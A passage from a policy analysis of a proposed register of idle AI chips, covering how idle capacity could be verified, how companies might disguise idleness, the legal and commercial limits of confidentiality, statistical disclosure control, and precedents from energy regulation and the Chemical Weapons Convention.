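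Logs, a separate meter for each large cluster and occasional inspections seem a reasonable combination for a national register. A company that falsely declared chips idle would have to keep several independent records consistent for months, and many employees could notice a discrepancy. It would be less convincing between rival governments, because a state could control the operator, the electricity company and the auditors.

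### Switching the chips off

A chip without power can't compute, so rivals who want strong evidence of a pause could agree to disconnect the idle chips. Inspectors would check that the racks had no electricity, seal them and leave cameras running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests more visible arrangements, such as taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table. The seals need only make tampering obvious. Ansari argues that equipment for AI agreements should have this aim, as nuclear safeguards do, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic.

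Disconnected chips can't serve as spare capacity. The example provider promises 16,000 chips within an hour, which it couldn't do if an inspector had to remove seals first. Disconnecting chips suits a pause of several weeks much better than it suits the spare chips a cloud provider keeps from day to day. It also wouldn't have suited the pauses of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic kept much of their other work going.

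Inspectors could count and seal the crates holding the 10,000 chips in the warehouse, then return a few times a year to check the seals. The 4,000 chips in repair are harder to check, because technicians need to open and test them. Inspectors could ask for repair records and examine a random sample.

### Reporting built into the chip

The best evidence would come from a counter inside each chip that recorded every operation and that nobody could reset. If the total was the same on 1 July and 30 September, the chip was idle all quarter. This would also work for chips in storage, since an inspector could read the counter once someone switched them on.

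H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power. Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. They could still help a national regulator that deals with cooperative companies. Stronger designs would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case beside the AI chip, or spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip itself. In one design, 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area.

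Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had it. If work had started in April 2026, wide coverage would arrive between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, most chips on any register would be unable to report on themselves securely.

### Keeping chips busy with worthless work

A company may also want to hide that its chips are idle. A government might tax idle chips, take them for an emergency, or reclaim a subsidy from a data centre that has too many. The company could avoid this by running pointless calculations on the chips. It could then truthfully declare them busy, because the definition used here counts any chip running a job as busy.

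An operator could avoid a tax on idle chips by running worthless work on them. A fully loaded chip uses about 0.6 kilowatts more than an idle one, which costs about 5 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. If the tax were 10 cents an hour, running worthless work would be cheaper than declaring the chips idle. Doing this on 16,000 chips would waste roughly 88 million kilowatt-hours and $7 million a year, so a register meant to reduce waste could increase it.

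A power meter can't show whether a chip is doing useful work, because a calculation that nobody wants can use as much energy as a valuable one. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter can't even confirm that a declared job ran. An operation counter has the same limit. Inspectors could repeat a small part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this method as medium, with one to five years of work ahead. Repeating the work would show that the company did the calculation it declared, but not that anybody needed the answer. Usefulness also can't be judged from the calculation alone, because genuine work sometimes produces nothing a company keeps, as with the three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February 2026.

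Companies could run worthless work to make idle chips look busy. For safety purposes, the simplest solution is to make them report total capacity as well, because such work doesn't change the number of chips they control. The government can also remove most of the incentive to disguise idle chips by not taxing or penalising idleness. That would be difficult if it wanted to use the register to control subsidies, since it would be collecting the figure in order to withdraw money from idle data centres.

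A regulator could check who is paying for the chips instead of whether they are running. A chip that no customer has rented is unsold, whatever program it is running, and auditors can compare the provider's rented chip-hours with its invoices and bank records. Faking a customer would require real payments, which are harder to arrange than a pointless program. This works for cloud providers, but a developer that uses only its own chips has no customer invoices for them, and officials would have little basis for deciding which of its experiments were worth running.

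## How far does commercial confidentiality limit such a register?

Commercial confidentiality limits what such a register can publish much more than what a regulator can collect. The best checks on a declaration use invoices, job logs and customer names, which cloud providers guard closely. Providers have good reasons to keep some of this secret, but most of those reasons concern what customers and rivals might learn, and a provider can give a regulator the information without revealing it to either.

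### What a provider could lose

Disclosing idle capacity most directly hurts a provider when it negotiates prices. The example provider charges $2 an hour for a chip, and running an idle chip adds about 5 cents an hour in electricity. In the short term, the provider gains from renting out an idle chip at any price above 5 cents an hour. Suppose a customer wants 4,000 chips for a year, which would cost about $70 million at the usual price. If the customer knows that 16,000 chips are unsold, it can hold out for a discount.

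A 10 per cent discount would cost the provider $7 million. If its existing tenants won the same discount when they renewed, it would lose about $123 million a year on its 70,000 rented chips. Filling in the forms might cost a company only about $33,000 a year, so the commercial loss could be thousands of times larger. These figures are illustrative, and no measurements of providers' actual losses are known.

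Customers can already guess much about a provider's spare capacity from its offers. A provider that offers 4,000 chips for the next day at a discount probably has plenty to spare. When chips are scarce, a provider may even want customers to know how few it has left. Disclosure would therefore hurt a provider most when its competitors also had spare chips, because customers could then take their business elsewhere.

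Idle chips can also indicate weak demand. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the 10,000 uninstalled chips cost the example provider $310 million. A lender that saw they had been idle for a year might charge a higher interest rate. This is a poor reason for secrecy, since lenders and investors have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the equipment they paid for is earning anything. But the number of idle chips alone could mislead them if the chips just could not be installed until a building opened next month.

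Figures for a single site may reveal more about a tenant than about the provider. If one AI developer rents a whole cluster of 16,000 chips and the cluster suddenly goes idle, rivals can infer that a training run has finished, failed or paused. A large block reserved from March could show when the next run will start. Carnegie Endowment's *Commercialization of Customer Data* (2022) reports that some business customers fear their cloud provider will use their data to compete with them in other lines of business. A public register could give every competitor similar insight.

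Publishing the location of idle chips is a security problem as much as a commercial one. Most large data centres are easy to find, but a warehouse full of uninstalled chips looks like any other warehouse, so publishing its address would help thieves and smugglers. A government could reasonably keep the address secret even if it published the number of chips.

### Secret from whom?

If the government keeps the figures from the public, as the EU does with individual centres' figures in its data-centre database, journalists, researchers and residents can't check them. Oversight then depends on how carefully officials read the declarations.

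A register can usually keep figures from competitors without weakening oversight much. A regulator looking for an unannounced training run doesn't need to tell one cloud provider how many unsold chips another has. The exception is a pause in AI development, when competitors themselves need the information. Even then, they don't need all of it, because a trusted inspector could confirm that a named cluster had done no training between two dates without revealing its size, location or tenants.

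Confidentiality would stop oversight outright only if companies could withhold information from the regulator. The main legal protections don't allow this when a valid law requires companies to report.

| Protection | Can a company use it to refuse a lawful demand? | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| EU and US trade-secret law | No | Rivals, employees and others who obtain, use or disclose a secret unlawfully |
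| Business-information exemption from US freedom-of-information requests | No | Release to members of the public who ask for records |
| Confidentiality under the Defense Production Act | No | Publication and disclosure by officials |
| Contract with a tenant | Usually not | Disclosure that no law requires |
| Another country's secrecy law | Sometimes | Sending data to foreign authorities |

### Trade secrets and requests from the public

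The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A provider's count of unsold chips could meet all these conditions, particularly if only a few employees can see it. But the Directive does not override rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to authorities in the public interest, or rules that let authorities publish what companies have given them.

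American law is similar. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen secrets but does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body. An older statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Congress could grant that authority by specifying, in the law creating the register, which figures officials should publish.

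In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets submitted to a federal agency could be property, and that disclosing them after promising confidentiality could require the government to pay compensation. If officials promised to keep figures on idle capacity secret and later published them, providers could seek compensation. It would therefore be wise to decide which figures will be public before the first declarations arrive.

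The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but its fourth exemption allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers commercial information that a company customarily and actually keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A provider would have a strong case for withholding its idle figures if it had never published them and had filed them under such an assurance. It could hardly claim that a figure was secret after promoting it to investors.

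### What the Defense Production Act allows

The US reporting rule proposed in 2024 relied on the Defense Production Act, and a later president could try to use the same power to ask about idle chips. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* allows the president to require reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it disobeys.

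Companies have some protection against careless demands for data. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. No agency is known to have such data on idle chips, so this check should be easy to pass. It would be harder to pass for electricity use if operators already filed the same figures with the Department of Energy. A company can also keep its original records on its own premises if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on what the records contain.

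Once a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The same penalties apply to anyone who wilfully fails to report. The example provider earns $10,000 in a little over four minutes, so prison is the more serious deterrent.

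The Act does not specify whether "disclosed" includes passing a declaration to another federal agency. Congress addressed that question for the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, in a paragraph it repealed in 1992. That paragraph generally let Congress and the Justice Department see the records but kept them from other agencies. A register law would need to be similarly precise, because an energy department might want the figures to plan power lines and a tax authority might want them to challenge a deduction. Companies would have more reason to report honestly if they knew which officials could read their declarations.

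The Defense Production Act's expiry date gives companies a better argument for refusing than trade-secret law does. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the reporting power is not among the four permanent provisions listed in Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text for a stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), which mentions extensions for a broad range of programmes but does not name the Act. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a separate bill that would extend the Act by five years.

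Under the reporting provision's own wording, the president may use the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Those words would have no effect if the power ended on the same day as the rest of the Act, yet Congress left the provision off the list of permanent ones. If the Act lapsed and the president then demanded figures on idle chips, a court might have to decide whether the power still existed. A company that had broken the law before the lapse would remain liable in either case.

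### Promises to tenants

A provider's contract may promise a tenant confidentiality, but such promises normally allow disclosures that the law requires. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of six large and small providers, including Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. They report that providers share records to meet legal obligations such as enforceable government requests. Providers also exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud, and give some to outside firms for marketing.

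Confidentiality agreements are a practical reason to make a register compulsory. If a ministry only asked the Malaysian colocation operators to report their clients' chips, these agreements could prevent them from answering, and even a provider that wanted to help might need permission from hundreds of tenants. A statute would normally override the agreements, and S.5054 would do so explicitly for the information it requires.

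A register of idle chips needs fairly little information about tenants' work, because the provider's records already show the idle hours. Heim and colleagues warn that some detailed measurements of a running machine could expose something about a customer's data. A quarterly average for a whole cluster would reveal much less than per-second readings from every chip.

Foreign law is harder to override. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the US government demanded data from an American company about its chips in Shanghai, Chinese law might forbid the company to comply. Governments can avoid this problem by registering only chips in their own territory, but an international register would require them to agree on what to share. Under the proposed treaty on superintelligence,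 a body overseen by the United States and China would receive the location of every declared cluster in both countries, and their armed forces might object to this more strongly than any cloud provider would.

### What rivals could do with the figures

Published capacity figures can also help companies keep prices high. Suppose three providers charge $2 per chip-hour, and the smallest has 8,000 idle chips. It could cut its price to $1.70, rent out those chips and earn about $30 million from them in a quarter. If a public register then showed its idle capacity falling to zero, the others would suspect a price cut and might match it. Knowing this, the smallest provider might never cut its price. A rival with 100,000 idle chips would be especially intimidating, because it could serve the smaller provider's customers as well as its own.

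Competition law in both the EU and the United States can penalise rivals that exchange sensitive information, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat capacity as potentially sensitive. However, a company that files separately with a regulator shares nothing with its rivals, so it couldn't cite this law as a reason to refuse. Publishing the figures would be riskier, because companies could then adjust their prices to one another without making an illegal agreement.

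In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, and economists who studied the case concluded that publication had probably helped the suppliers coordinate. Publishing idle computing capacity carries less of this risk, because capacity data are less useful for coordination than prices and chips are less alike than loads of concrete. But a few large companies dominate both markets, which makes each company's behaviour easier to follow.

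Heim and colleagues expect tighter oversight of compute providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only the largest providers and customers. That seems right if reports are confidential. Publishing each provider's figures could affect competition more, since the largest providers are most able to influence prices.

### Why a total can reveal one company's figure

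A government might publish only the national total. This works when many companies contribute similar amounts, but it can fail badly when one or two dominate. Statistical agencies often test for this with the p-percent rule, under which they withhold a total if

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p per cent of the largest contribution.

Suppose the largest provider has 100,000 idle chips, the second has 60,000, and the only other provider has 8,000. If p is 15, the remainder after subtracting the two largest counts from the total must be at least 15% of the largest count, or 15,000. It is only 8,000, so the agency must withhold the total of 168,000.

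The reason is that the second-largest provider can subtract its own 60,000 idle chips from the total and learn that the other two hold 108,000 between them. Under the rule, the agency assumes that this provider can also guess the small provider's figure to within 100 per cent, which here means between zero and 16,000. The largest provider must then have between 92,000 and 108,000. That range is within 8 per cent of the true figure, and the agency wanted to prevent any estimate closer than 15 per cent.

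Suppose a fourth provider with 10,000 idle chips joins the register. The remainder rises to 18,000, and the agency can publish the new total of 178,000. The second-largest provider can now estimate only that the largest has between 82,000 and 118,000 idle chips. But if it shared figures with the fourth provider, there would be only 8,000 chips they didn't know about, and they could again estimate the largest provider's count to within 8 per cent. An agency that suspects companies of cooperating can use a stricter version of the rule, which subtracts the whole group's contributions.

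A simple minimum number of contributors doesn't solve the problem. The original example has three providers, enough to meet the EU database's minimum for showing an average for a category of data centres. Even the number of contributors can be revealing. In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* instructs statisticians not to reveal the exact number behind a figure if it is fewer than five.

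Withholding one total may force the agency to withhold others. If it published a national total of 400,000 idle chips and regional figures of 132,000 and 100,000, anyone could work out that the missing region had 168,000. The agency would have to withhold a second region's figure too. In a country with only a few regions and a few large providers, most of the table could end up blank.

The agency should also keep the value of p secret. Suppose outsiders can calculate from the rest of the table that a hidden total lies between 80,000 and 120,000. If they know that the agency set this range at exactly 20 per cent either side of the total, they can deduce that the total is 100,000.

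Comparing totals from two quarters could also reveal confidential information. The total might pass the test both times but fall from 178,000 chips to 162,000 in the quarter when one provider announced a large new customer. Rivals could reasonably guess that the customer took about 16,000 chips. Officials would therefore need to check both the total and what any change in it would reveal.

Commercial confidentiality does not prevent officials from collecting the figures. British businesses must answer the Office for National Statistics' surveys, but the Office needs a firm's written consent before publishing a table that would reveal that firm's information. The same rules on collection and publication would suit a register of idle chips.

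### What the remedies cost

A register could use tiered access, in which the officials who run it see every field, other agencies see what they need for a stated purpose, and the public sees totals that pass the p-percent rule. Approved researchers could work with the full figures in a secure room and take away only results that officials had checked, as some statistical agencies allow. Oversight would suffer little, except that outsiders would lose the chance to notice mistakes. The main danger is a leak, because the complete register would list the country's most valuable chips and their addresses.

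Delayed publication protects figures that become less commercially sensitive over time. If most customers negotiate yearly contracts, last year's idle capacity figures are much less useful to them than this month's. But in the example of the 18-day training run in August 2027, a one-year delay would keep the third-quarter figures from the public until October 2028, although the regulator would have them by 15 October 2027. Delay also doesn't protect the address of a warehouse that is still in use.

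The government could publish bands instead of exact figures. A band of 10,000 to 20,000 would include both the example provider's 16,000 unsold chips on 30 September and its quarterly average of 12,870, hiding a difference that amounted to about 6.9 million chip-hours. Bands can therefore show the public roughly how much capacity is free, but they are useless for finding training runs. They also reveal more near a boundary. If a provider moves into a lower band just after renting out 200 chips, its rivals can guess that it was close to the boundary.

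Independent auditors could keep some details even from the regulator by inspecting the provider's logs and invoices and reporting only whether its declaration was correct. This might reassure tenants, but if a customer split a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among four providers, each provider's auditor would see only about 1.75 million chip-hours, and nobody would see the total. The regulator would also have to decide who chooses and pays the auditors, since an auditor who depends on the provider for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient.

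Cryptographic proofs could reduce how much data a provider has to reveal. At the end of each hour, the provider could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of its log that reveals nothing about the contents. If the provider later changed the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. An inspector could then choose 200 hours at random and ask to see only those entries. The provider could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, to prove that its idle total for the quarter was below a limit.

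These methods can prove that a record hasn't changed or that a calculation on it is correct, but not that the record was true when the provider made it. If the scheduler listed a busy chip as idle, the fingerprint would still match the false record. Heim and colleagues described a possible improvement, confidential computing, in which protected hardware lets a customer prove facts about a job without exposing its code or data. They expected it to need further development.

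Cryptography can hide each provider's figure, but it doesn't change what the total reveals. The three providers in the earlier example could add up their idle chips without showing one another their figures. Each pair would agree on a secret number, which one provider would add to its figure and the other would subtract from its own. They might then report 142,000, 35,000 and −9,000, which still add up to 168,000. Nobody could work out an individual figure from these reports alone. But the second-largest provider would still know its own figure of 60,000 and could subtract it from the total as before.

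For a national register, tiered access with delayed public totals seems the best compromise. It gives the regulator complete figures, and its main drawback is reduced public scrutiny. Auditors and proofs are more useful between governments that don't trust each other with the full register, because without them those governments may share no information at all.

### Spare capacity in other industries

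Companies in several industries already have to disclose their spare capacity, or enough information for others to calculate it.

| Industry | What companies disclose | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation in the EU | Capacity, outages and output of large generating units | The public |
| Electricity transmission in the United States | How much more power a line can carry for new customers | Customers, through a shared online system |
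| Interstate gas pipelines in the United States | Design capacity, scheduled flows and capacity still available | The public |
| Certain chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Production capacity and past production | An international inspectorate |

Under the EU's Regulation 543/2013, the public can see the name, location and capacity of every generating unit of at least 100 megawatts. When a unit's availability changes by 100 megawatts or more, its operator must report the change in time for it to be published within an hour. Each unit's output appears five days later. If a 500-megawatt unit was working normally and produced 300 megawatts, anyone can calculate that it had 200 to spare. The example fleet's 86 megawatts would fall just below the 100-megawatt threshold, which by the usual rule of thumb would supply about 100,000 H100s.

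The example of European generators shows that a government can require competitors to publish detailed capacity figures. But the reason for doing so is much stronger in electricity, because supply must match demand at every moment and a sudden outage can change the price for a whole region, while idle chips don't cause blackouts. The grid operator also measures what each large unit produces, whereas nobody outside a data centre can easily measure what a cluster computes. And a generating unit's output reveals little about any particular customer's plans.

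The US rules on transmission lines have a different purpose. Since 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has required the companies that run the lines to post how much capacity is available to others. Many of those companies also sold electricity, so they could have harmed competitors by pretending that a line was full. Google has a similar conflict of interest in AI, because it rents out chips and also trains its own models. A rival developer that Google turned away might like to know whether all the chips were really in use.

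But FERC also regulates transmission rates and requires the companies to serve customers on equal terms. Even if a customer knows a line has spare capacity, it has less room to bargain than it would with a cloud provider, which sets its own prices and can generally choose its customers. Publishing spare capacity therefore does a transmission company much less commercial harm. A register wouldn't give anyone the right to rent the idle chips it listed, so a government that wanted to stop cloud providers from favouring their own AI divisions would also need rules on access.

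FERC's rules for interstate gas pipelines are the closest precedent for distinguishing unsold chips from rented ones. Pipelines must post their design capacity, the amount scheduled to flow and the capacity still available, including capacity that existing customers offer for resale. Readers can therefore tell capacity that nobody has bought from capacity that a customer has reserved but isn't using. Pipelines must also publish the names of customers with firm contracts and the rates they pay, which a cloud provider would consider extremely sensitive. These disclosure rules, like those for transmission, apply where prices are regulated. Gas is also nearly uniform, while a customer that needs 128 connected chips of one model can't use 128 scattered chips of another.

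The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for a safety register, because its purpose is to find misuse and its inspectorate keeps confidential information from the public. For chemicals on its second list, whose uses include making weapons, plants above certain thresholds must declare exact figures for their production capacity and the previous year's output, so inspectors can calculate the unused capacity. The treaty requires less detail about chemicals on the third list, which are less dangerous and which industry produces in large quantities. Companies declare their production of these only in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

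Chemical companies also have trade secrets, yet they accept visits from foreign inspectors under a treaty that lets the companies protect sensitive equipment and documents. AI companies would therefore find it hard to argue that counting idle chips is impossible in principle. But the treaty measures a plant's annual capacity to make a particular chemical. The plant may need new equipment to make something else, and its products leave traces that inspectors can sample. A computing cluster can switch within hours from serving customers to training a forbidden model, and a yearly declaration would not show the switch.
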